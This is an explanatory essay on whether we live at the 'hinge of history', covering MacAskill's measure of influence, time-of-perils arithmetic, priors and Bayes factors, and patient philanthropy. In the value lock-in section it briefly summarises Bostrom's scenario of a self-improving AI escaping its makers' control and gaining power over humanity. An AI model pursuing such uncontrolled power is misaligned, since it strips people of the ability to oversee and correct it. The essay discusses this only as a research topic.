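# The hinge of history: are we living at the most influential time ever?

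## What the claim says and why people believe it

The hinge of history hypothesis is the view that we are living in a period, the "hinge of history", in which people have far more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its name. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history". Parfit wrote that science had changed the world faster than ever before and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

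He went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015. He said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only we could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and ours may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

In his books, Parfit asserts the claim while discussing other topics and gives no argument for it, as William MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. The talk has one short argument: dangers such as a large asteroid threaten everyone only while everyone lives on one planet, so the critical period ends once people have settled others. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), has an encyclopedia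 entry, *Hinge of history*, that lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed the claim.

Most people who believe the hinge hypothesis are also longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, and in its strong form matter most, in judging what we do now. Someone can hold this view and still think that people in 2300 will be better placed to affect the far future. But MacAskill (2019) remarked that people often held both beliefs in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the forum post that opened the current debate. Many longtermists he knew would have put the probability of the hinge hypothesis above 30%.

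### What "influential" means

"The most important time in history" could mean many things, and MacAskill chose a meaning that bears on whether to spend money on doing good now or invest it for later. He defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it on direct work then rather than investing it. In the 2019 post he put this as a choice about which longtermist altruist to give one extra unit of resources, which the altruist has to spend on direct work. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give the unit to an altruist living then.

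MacAskill's measure is how much one unit of resources can do, so a time can be momentous without scoring highly. More of consequence may have happened in the 20th century than in the 17th, but the world of the 17th century had about a fifth as many people, so one altruist might have had more effect then. Missed opportunities also count. An acquaintance of Hitler's who foresaw his whole career in 1910 and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential by this measure, even if they let the opportunity pass.

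The measure of influence also includes knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. The moment was pivotal, but the hunter-gatherer was not influential, because nobody in that position could have turned resources into expected good. MacAskill deliberately combines pivotality and knowledge because a donor choosing when to spend money needs to consider both. Suppose we have a 60% chance of choosing the right project, our successors will have an 80% chance, and the right project is worth one unit of value in either case. Judged by our values, a unit of resources is then worth 0.6 if we spend it and 0.8 if they do. People at a less pivotal time can be more influential than we are simply because they understand more.

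Counting only direct spending keeps the comparison fair. Earlier generations can always invest their money and pass a larger sum to later ones. If that counted, they would tend to come out ahead however poor their own opportunities were. So when MacAskill judges that a well-educated European of 1600 was less influential than we are, he means only that the European's money would have done less good if spent in 1600 than ours would if spent today.

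Strictly, the measure applies to a particular person at a particular time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic may live at the most influential time ever but have no access to the opportunities that make it so.

### Two forms of the claim

MacAskill uses this measure to state the hinge of history claim (HH), that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Very most" is loose, and he suggests the million most influential people as one way to make it precise. HH also requires that an astronomical number of people will live, so someone who expects humanity to die out in 2100 whatever anyone does rejects it.

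The restricted claim, which is weaker, is that we are among the most influential of the billions or hundreds of billions of people who will live in the next 1,000 years. MacAskill took it up after a critic, Greg Lewis, objected that comparisons with the remote past and the remote future make no difference to what anyone should do. Nobody can send money to the past, and people could save it for roughly a thousand years at most. Neither claim is enough to decide whether to act now, because that also depends on how much invested money would grow.

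Both claims differ from Parfit's. He was speaking of "the next few centuries", while MacAskill is speaking of the people alive today. If influence peaks in 2200, Parfit was right, but people then can do more with a unit of resources than we can, which is a reason to save for them. The restricted claim also covers a shorter period than Parfit had in mind. He compared the next few centuries with the whole of human history, and comparing them only with the rest of the millennium would be a much weaker claim.

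The dispute is about how probable each claim is, and it uses terms from statistics. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. For example, evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 9%. MacAskill thinks the prior for the hinge claim is very far below 1%, so people who believe it need a strong case.

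### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a story that might repeat itself on many worlds, in which life evolves, intelligent beings appear and develop science, and they suddenly have the means to destroy themselves. Some civilizations survive by setting limits on what anyone may do, and the others perish. People who believe Earth is in such a period say that it began with nuclear weapons and that engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger. They expect that within a few centuries people will either become wise enough to handle their technology or spread to other planets, and the risk will become very low.

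Toby Ord made the case at length in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, counting both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He attributes almost two thirds of that risk to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

A high risk this century is not enough to make this the most influential time. If the risk will be even higher next century, people alive then may have better opportunities. If nobody can lower it, knowing about it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. And if it never falls, there is no long future to protect. With a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and the sum of those chances over every i from 1 up is (1 − r)/r, the expected number of further centuries. If r is one in six, that number is five, and the chance of lasting a hundred centuries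 is about one in 80 million.

David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, turned this arithmetic into an objection, using a model that he credits to Ord. Let each century of human life have value v, and suppose that a project cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r, and getting through is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected centuries after it. The project is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, whether the risk had been 20% or 2%. In this model, higher risk makes no difference to the value of a proportional cut and lowers the value of a cut by a fixed number of percentage points, although people who believe risk is high usually think this makes their work more urgent.

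A time of perils changes the result, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human life, when the risk during the perils is 20% per century:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
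| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend and will have a long and happy life if they survive, so they have good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they do better to enjoy the time they have left.

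So believers have to explain why risk should fall a thousandfold or more within a few centuries, even though technology will presumably keep growing more powerful. Thorstad finds the usual explanations weak. Sagan and Ord hope for greater wisdom, including more unity among nations. But if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to care about existential risk. That increase is far smaller than the two-thousandfold fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%.

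Thorstad finds more merit in an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner put forward in 2020. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises with development and later falls. Thorstad objected that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks people fear most come from technology. That objection is now weaker, because in a newer version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), technology is the source of risk and the curve is still one way development can reduce it. His other objection seems stronger. The curve depends on someone choosing a sensible level of safety spending for the whole world, but each government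 prefers that others pay.

The best reply to Thorstad does not depend on any one of these explanations. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas appear throughout much of this debate, gave it in a 2022 forum comment. He listed seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. They include cheap detection of pathogens everywhere, settlements in space, AI that blocks hostile AI, and AI enforcement that could keep a treaty against weapons of mass destruction in force for billions of years. His more important point is that nobody knows the future level of risk, so the expected length of the future is an average over the possibilities, and the safe ones dominate that average because they last so long. If a lasting safe state is 50% likely, the expected future is half as long as it would be if safety were certain, which is still enormous. Shulman says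 that to avoid this conclusion, Thorstad needs to be well over 99% confident that no such state will ever come about.

The figures in Thorstad's own table show that a small probability can greatly raise the project's expected value. If the case worth 160 centuries has a 1% probability and a constant risk of 20% has the other 99%, the project is worth about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value if the risk never falls. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *x-risk agnosticism*, therefore asks only for some non-trivial credence in a time of perils. Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, which is far from showing that it deserves almost no credence. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the perils, because it would need a paper of its own, but two of Shulman's seven reasons depend on that possibility.

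A 1% chance of a time of perils can justify a good deal of work on reducing risk, but it leaves the hinge claim 99% likely to be false, at least if the claim rests on this argument alone. Shulman puts the chance of reaching a safe state above 50%, which supports the claim much more strongly, but his estimate is a judgement about seven developments that have yet to happen.

Another reply, made in the comments on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), is that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose you think the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. If civilisation survives for twenty centuries, you should then be almost 99% sure that the lower figure was right. This makes a long future easier to believe in, but it is poor support for the claim that we live at the hinge of history, because in the worlds where civilisation survives,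 this century was probably never so dangerous. Another commenter warned against double-counting by taking the high risk from worlds that stay dangerous and the vast future from worlds that were always safe, since a time of perils requires both in the same world.

### Value lock-in

The other main argument for the hinge claim is based on value lock-in, not extinction. Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates the idea mainly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect AI to cause it.

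They argue that people will at some point build an AI system that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement would make it better at making further ones, until, perhaps within days or weeks, it was more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It would then have power over the human species and every resource it could reach in the universe. How that power was used would depend on the system's goals if its makers had failed to control it, and otherwise on their preferences, and they might be everyone or a small group. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls controlling such a system "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether we succeed or fail.

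If people alive now can affect how the transition goes, this story implies the full hinge claim, that ours is the most influential time ever and not just one of several very influential times. This is because there will be little left to influence after the lock-in. MacAskill notes that earlier people may still have mattered a great deal if they prevented an extinction or shaped the values of the people alive at the lock-in.

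Superintelligence is only one way that values could become locked in. MacAskill credits Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives and values of the next. AI, genetic engineering or some advanced form of brainwashing could make that possible. This version doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence, the part of Bostrom's story that critics most often doubt. It does require the engineered values to last. A regime that controls its children's values for a century hasn't locked them in if later generations come to hold different ones.

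Estimates of how close the moment is depend on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most cognitive work. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and AI has advanced quickly since.

### One planet and fast growth

Two further arguments start from ways in which the present is clearly unusual and don't depend on any particular technology. MacAskill rejects the hinge claim but grants that both arguments have force.

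The first is that everyone still lives on one planet. If people settle the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many worlds, and our position will have been rare. For now, a single catastrophe could end everything, as Parfit said in his talk. Civilisation is also small, so any given sum is a larger share of total resources than it would be in a larger civilisation. And an idea can reach almost anyone on Earth at once, whereas a message to the nearest other star system takes four years and one across the galaxy takes 100,000. MacAskill thinks this should make us considerably more confident in the hinge claim, mainly because civilisation is still so small.

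He finds the point about catastrophes less convincing. An asteroid collision has a chance of about one in a hundred million per year, and people would probably survive one. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the risk from all causes at one in six. Most of the danger comes from things like hostile AI, and a system able to kill everyone on Earth could kill a colony on Mars with little more difficulty. Thorstad makes the same point against the hope that settling space will end the time of perils. He allows that the distance between stars might protect people, but only after many millennia. That delay also weakens the rest of the argument, because all the generations in between would share our advantage. MacAskill thinks we may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the inner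 solar system could send a message from one side to the other in about an hour.

MacAskill regards the argument from growth, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, as the strongest. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year and cannot keep doing so for long. Even at 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, which comes to 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So fast growth must be a brief period in any long history, and we are living in it. If you think there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period, you should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the 10,000 years around us. The most influential time is also more likely to fall in such a period if the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, because people are most likely to make them when they are inventing fastest.

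However, fast change has a drawback for longtermists. In a stable world they can carry out very long projects that others neglect, but these projects fail when technology keeps changing unpredictably. MacAskill's more serious reservation is that the argument picks out a period of ten thousand years, which is a tiny part of a future that might last billions but is still a hundred centuries. The argument gives no reason to pick our century over the next one or the one after.

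## The argument from a low prior, and the replies

MacAskill thinks the prior probability of the hinge claim is so low that the usual kinds of argument can't make it likely. He sets this prior with the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who ever live. If n people ever live, your prior for being among the m most influential is m/n. The rule seems reasonable in ordinary cases. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so if you live there, someone who knows nothing about your jokes should put the chance that you are one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

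In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he applied this reasoning to centuries. He set the end of time at a trillion years from now, roughly when the last stars will form naturally, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting until then. That chance alone adds a million centuries (0.01% of 10 billion) to the expected future, which gives a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 that ours is the most influential. He thought this too low, because later centuries have fewer future people left to affect. Counting only the first tenth of the period raised it to 1 in 100,000. He called the argument very rough and said he didn't know what the right prior was.

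In the later book chapter, MacAskill sets the prior by counting people. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If people also settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each star as on Earth, the total is a trillion trillion. The prior that we are among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is one in a hundred million.

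### How much evidence it would take

How far evidence can raise so low a prior depends on its Bayes factor. (A footnote in the chapter mistakenly defines this as the posterior odds, which already include the prior, but the chapter's arithmetic uses the correct quantity.)

MacAskill supposes that people at the real hinge would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that people at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing such evidence. The 1% would be about right if people in one of the past hundred centuries had equally good reason to think their time decisive. He considers it conservative, given early Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. The Bayes factor is therefore 1/0.01, or 100. A prior of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 100 gives 100 to 99,999, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, or odds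 of 1 to 9, you would need a factor of about 11,000, which MacAskill rounds to 10,000.

For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and by one common convention a Bayes factor of 100 is "decisive". The arguments for value lock-in and the time of perils are informal, concern events that haven't happened, and had received little close criticism from outsiders when MacAskill wrote. He cannot see why they should count as stronger evidence than a good trial, let alone thousands of times stronger.

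A low prior alone does not justify doubt. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe your eyes when you see the cards dealt out. But if they come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, you start to doubt that anyone shuffled them. That order is as likely as any other under a fair shuffle, but now a plausible alternative explanation would make it likely. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is like the perfect deck, and he thinks the hinge claim is fishy because we may have reasoned badly. We see our own time more vividly than any other. People who want more work on extinction risk, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger. And people have wrongly feared many new technologies, including trains and bicycles. If he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century, he would have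 no such reason to suspect a mistake.

His posterior in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". Getting to 1% from a prior of 1 in 100,000 takes a Bayes factor of about 1,000. So he was willing to treat some of the evidence, such as the fact that we live on one planet during a burst of growth, as far stronger than "decisive".

The 2019 post also includes a version of the worry based on simulations. Later civilisations would probably simulate the most influential period more often than any other, so if we seem to live in it, we may well be in a simulation, where our actions do much less for the far future. Shulman replied that copies do not reduce the originals' influence. For example, if the people at the real hinge affect 10^60 future lives and simulators copy them 10^50 times, almost everything still depends on what the originals do.

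### Ord's declining prior

Toby Ord replied in the comments that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its prior. He agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a uniform prior, but thought a uniform prior was the wrong choice. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance in every century until it occurs, the first century is its most likely date, because it can happen in the second only if it didn't happen in the first. So the prior should decline over time.

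Let p be the unknown chance that the event happens in any given century. Laplace's rule of succession treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n centuries without the event is (1 − p)^n, so after n such centuries the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Its average, 1/(n + 2), is the chance that the event happens in the next century. You get the same answer by adding two imaginary centuries to the record, one with the event and one without it. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding half an observation of each kind instead of a whole one, and the chance becomes ½/(n + 1), or 1/(2n + 2).

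*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two rules give roughly 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years, since people cause these events. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treats the coming century as a twentieth of human history. The chances then rise to about 5% and 2.5%, and he thinks the evidence could easily raise them above 10%.

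Scott Alexander defends a similar way of counting in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply to the writer Freddie deBoer. Asteroids strike at an even rate over calendar time, so someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has about a 0.03% chance of living through the largest strike in that period. But new apocalyptic weapons were more likely to appear in the 20th century than in a century around 184,500 BC.

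One of MacAskill's objections to Ord's method was that the result depends on when you start counting, and he saw no reason to start at the origin of our species rather than the origin of mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord replied that early populations were so small that starting earlier hardly changes a count of lives. That is true, but starting at the industrial revolution would still change the count.

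He also objected that the probabilities don't sum to 1. If only three people will ever live, Laplace's rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These sum to 3/4, but the total should be 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. By the same reasoning, the first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they knew that billions would follow.

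Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives like this when the total population is fixed. He would use it where the future population is radically unknown, or where one occurrence rules out later ones. This seems to answer the objection, because if the three people are waiting for a lock-in, the missing quarter is the chance that none comes in their lifetimes. But it also shows that Ord and MacAskill were assigning priors to different claims. Ord's figures are for an extinction or lock-in happening this century, and MacAskill wanted the probability that we are the most influential people. These probabilities could differ, since a lock-in might be coming that we can do nothing about. Ord replied that if one did happen this century, it would hardly be surprising if this century were the most influential.

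Ord's method has one serious problem, which he conceded. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of getting through n centuries with no such event is 1/(n + 1), so the chance of getting through 2,000 of them was only 1 in 2,001. Ord said this "reflects poorly on the prior" but didn't rule it out. (If he counts by lives and n is 20, the chance is 1 in 21, which is a much smaller problem.) MacAskill argued that someone unsure which of many such priors to use should take 2,000 uneventful centuries as strong evidence for the ones that make the event very rare. Ord had argued that giving his prior even a modest weight alongside MacAskill's would leave the hinge claim with a substantial probability, but he accepted that MacAskill's point might weaken or remove this effect.

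Ord also objected that the uniform prior treats extinction or permanent lock-in next century as almost impossible, even after the evidence is taken into account. Another commenter tested both approaches against the past and noted that a prior as flat as MacAskill's would have made it absurdly unlikely that life would reach the Moon in humanity's first million years rather than in the millions of years to come. Someone else pointed out that Ord's kind of prior would have made it absurdly unlikely for such events to take as long as they did.

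### Being early

The chapter discusses this only in a footnote, where MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to count the reasons for this as evidence, through the arguments from one planet and fast growth, and keep the prior uniform. In the comments he had said that not much depends on which approach you use.

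That accounting is correct, but it undermines the comparison with randomised trials. If a trillion trillion people will live, your prior for being among the first hundred billion or so is about one in ten trillion. Yet anyone who expects a future that large readily accepts, from ordinary historical evidence, that we are this early. So evidence can overcome an extremely low prior, and the evidence that we are early may already overcome most of the improbability of the hinge claim, before we consider AI or pathogens.

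Buck Shlegeris develops this point in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020). If about a tenth of all people who have ever lived are alive today, then living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion people. He thinks the suspicious part of our position is how early it is. It isn't strange for early times to be influential, because when there were very few people, a volcanic eruption could have killed them all.

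But he concludes that if we should distrust any reasoning that puts us in an exceptional position, we should also doubt that we are early. Then either the future will be short or we are probably in a simulation. The first possibility is close to the doomsday argument: we would be surprisingly early if vast numbers of people were still to come, so they probably aren't. MacAskill avoids this argument by accepting the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that there are many people. The two effects cancel out, leaving the question of how influential we are among those people.

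### If the future may be short

Mogensen (2022) raises a different objection in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill's hinge claim requires an astronomical number of people to live, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a period in which our survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a serious risk that there will be hardly any.

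Uncertainty about the size of the future population changes the prior. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If N is n, the chance that you are among the million most influential of them is 1/n. When you don't know N, the chance is the average of 1/n over all possible values of N, weighted by their probabilities. This average is E(1/N), the expected value of 1/N. It can be very different from 1/E(N), which you get by working out the expected population first and then dividing, because large populations dominate E(N) and small ones dominate E(1/N).

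Mogensen considers a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If N is counted in millions, that generation is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the right answer, E(1/N). If the other 90% is a future with a trillion trillion people, 1/E(N) is still about one in a million trillion, which is thirteen orders of magnitude too low.

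That rules out the chapter's most extreme figure as a prior for Mogensen's version of the claim. But 1 in 77,000 is still small, and close to the figure MacAskill gave in 2019 for a century. The correction changes the prior for centuries much more than the prior for people. William Kiely had noted in the comments on the 2019 post that if civilisation ends this century, ours is automatically the most influential century remaining, so the prior can't be lower than the chance of extinction. With a 1% risk in each century and a maximum of 1,000 centuries, he got a prior of about 4.65%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the version that Mogensen shared on the forum in 2023, included past people and put the prior for this century at less than 0.987%, compared with less than 10^-18 by MacAskill's method.

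MacAskill conceded to Kiely that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a huge one, and that longtermists care about the huge one. In March 2020 he edited the post so that the prior is 1/n given that civilisation lasts n centuries, and the claim to assess is that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. The edit also answers an objection from Shlegeris, who had calculated that a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, at a constant risk, implies an extinction risk of only 0.00000009% per century. A low prior for the edited claim implies nothing about the risk of extinction, because the claim doesn't cover worlds where we die out.

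The two formulations test different claims. E(1/N) gives the chance that we outrank everyone who comes after us, including cases where almost nobody does, so its value could be high even if we are helpless. MacAskill's version tests the stronger claim, found in accounts of lock-in and the time of perils, that our choices decide the fate of a vast civilisation. But it leaves out the worlds where we could have secured that future and failed. Kiely objected to this, with good reason. MacAskill's own measure of influence counts missed opportunities, so a generation that failed to secure a future it could have saved would be extremely influential, yet under his version the hinge claim would be false of it.

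The prior is much less of an obstacle for the restricted claim, which covers only the next 1,000 years, though MacAskill says that this claim is also unlikely to begin with. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin imagines that the coming millennium has one 20-year period when it is best to spend money meant for doing good. The chance that we are in it is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. The table gives the Bayes factor needed to raise each of the main priors to 1 in 10.

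| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | about 10^17 |
| This is the most influential century (2019 estimate) | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| We are among the million most influential people from now on, if this generation has a 10% chance of being the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
| Extinction or lock-in happens this century (Laplace, counting centuries) | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
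| The best 20 years for spending in the next 1,000 are now | 1 in 50 | 5 |
| Extinction or lock-in happens this century (Laplace, counting lives) | 1 in 20 | 2 |

A Bayes factor of 100, which MacAskill was willing to allow, would raise Snodin's prior of 1 in 50 to about two in three. But MacAskill allowed it for the claim about all of history, and living on one planet during fast growth hardly sets us apart from people in 2300. Defending the restricted claim requires evidence about the next few decades in particular.

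### How people have judged their own times

The estimate of 100 rests on how often people wrongly think they live at a decisive moment. In MacAskill's example, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to crush the rival states and unify China, writing, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." Qin did unify China, so the opportunity was real, but Li Si could not compare it with those of other ages. MacAskill allows that some of the American founders may have been better judges. John Adams expected their institutions to last for thousands of years and thought it vital that they begin well.

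People have also made the opposite mistake of assuming that their own time is ordinary. A commenter on the 2019 post described how Lucretius, in ancient Rome, noticed that the arts were still improving and inferred that "our world is in its youth", rather than that Greece and Rome were unusual. About 1,800 years later, Isaac Newton saw inventions accumulating and explained them in much the same way. He thought that comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, so people had only a short past and were still catching up. This assumption that their time was ordinary led both men to explain away progress that really was exceptional.

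MacAskill replied that such cases don't make the hinge claim more likely. Even if people sometimes overlook real change, that is no reason to trust them when they say they have found it. He added that if each generation is more influential than the one before, we should save for our successors.

Other commenters questioned whether false alarms are as common as MacAskill supposes. One suggested that before about 1500 most people probably saw history as stagnant or cyclical and were right to think that nobody could change it, and that the main exceptions may have been religious sects awaiting the end of the world. If people wrongly see strong signs of a hinge in one century out of a thousand rather than one in a hundred, the Bayes factor is 1,000 and his prior of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1%. Nobody in the exchange had counted the false alarms, and MacAskill described his own examples of misplaced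 fears about technology as "just anecdotes".

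## Whether to act now or invest for later

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge claim doesn't depend on a prior. He argues that if influentialness has been rising for centuries because people keep learning, we should expect the rise to continue, and we should leave our money to future people who can use it better.

MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European of 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. This person had never heard of most of the natural dangers to humanity and could have done nothing about them. They also thought slavery was natural, so their idea of a better world would have been very different from ours. MacAskill thinks that if they wanted to help the far future, they should have passed their money on to us.

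MacAskill finds the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear, because people could by then have known about some risks from new technology. He still thinks we are better placed, since scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We also still have large gaps in our knowledge. For example, nobody knows how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. These gaps are a reason to wait, but not forever, because he expects learning to slow down eventually and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

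Whether moral progress is a reason to invest for later depends on what you think morality is. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill grants that a Victorian who saw moral views as personal preferences might have done better to act at once than to leave money to later people with different values. He leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, and so expects later people to know more of them.

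### Whether influence has really been rising

Carl Shulman disputed the trend in the comments on the 2019 post. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing had discussed the possibility of an AI disaster, and people had feared engineered plagues since the early 20th century. A longtermist movement in 1960 could have identified both problems and would have been almost alone in working on them. Shulman thought this mattered a great deal, because the people who start a field achieve far more per person than those who later expand it by 1%. He thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than 2019 for one more altruist to work directly on existential risk.

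He added two reasons to expect influence to fall over the very long run. First, as the population grows, any given sum becomes a smaller share of the total. Second, a later hinge is worth saving for only if no extinction or lock-in happens before it. If the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 each year, one will almost certainly happen within a million years.

MacAskill called these powerful arguments and said he should have included them. He had written that a longtermist a few decades earlier would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology, but now described this as "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He also accepted that it may be a good time to act when only a few people care about the long-run future. But he maintained that influence requires both an opportunity and the knowledge to use it, and that a small population can't make up for the lack of either.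 If nobody can reliably shape the far future until computers are the size of solar systems, the most influential time will come then, however many people are alive.

I think the comparison with 1600 is convincing but doesn't help much with the decision.

Whether to act now or invest for later depends on the recent trend in influence. If Shulman is right about 1960, influence rose for centuries and has since started to fall.

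Mogensen questions whether people's influence has been rising over time. MacAskill compares us with earlier people but gives little evidence that they were more influential than their own ancestors. MacAskill's evidence therefore suggests that we are exceptional, a claim that has a low prior under his own self-sampling rule.

Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he suggests that shaping religious institutions may have been a good opportunity for direct spending in 1600. Both work by changing what later people value. We also can't define investment as anything done for distant benefits, because then everything longtermists do would be investment. Much of what people in 1600 could do for the future was to influence their successors, so if that counts as investment, they will seem to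 have had little influence.

His last objection is that we can't tell whether to save just from a rise in the value of spending. Suppose investing has always been worth exactly as much as spending, and both have become more valuable. We would then have no reason from history to prefer either. This is correct, but it requires unusual conditions. If money grows on average, and its later owners can do more good with each pound, investing must be worth more than spending. The two can stay equal only if savers lose money on average, for instance because rulers seize it or heirs use it for something else. So the inductive argument supports saving only if invested money is likely enough to survive.

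### Patient philanthropy

Philip Trammell, the economist who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, has developed the case for patient philanthropy, which means investing money meant for doing good in order to spend more later, perhaps centuries later. In his basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good a funder does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns diminish, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are. MacAskill calls this scale factor influentialness.

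If h is the scale factor and x is the amount spent, the good done is h × u(x), where u is a function that rises more slowly as x grows. With u(x) = log x, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and an extra pound adds about h/x. Shulman pointed out that under these returns, it is best to spend ten times as much, rather than everything, at a time that is ten times as influential.

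Trammell's main reason for waiting, given in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), is that most people are impatient. Suppose people will be richer next year, so improving their lives by the same amount will cost 4% more, but investments return 6%. The two-point gap exists because people prefer benefits sooner and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A funder who cares equally about welfare at all times can gain about 2% a year by waiting.

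Land prices reflect the same impatience. Trammell says a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of buying the land outright. Someone who buys land and leases it out for a century therefore pays about 10% of the price, net of the lease income, for the right to use it after the lease ends.

He also calculated how long it would take for investing to do more good than giving now, even if poverty disappeared. After 279 years at 4.4% a year, money would have grown about 165,000 times, while people in rich countries, growing 2% richer each year, would be about 250 times richer than now. By his estimate, giving the money to them would then do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest today. This assumes that extra money never stops improving people's lives. He doesn't recommend the plan, but uses it to show how much compound growth can offset the smaller benefit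 of giving to richer people.
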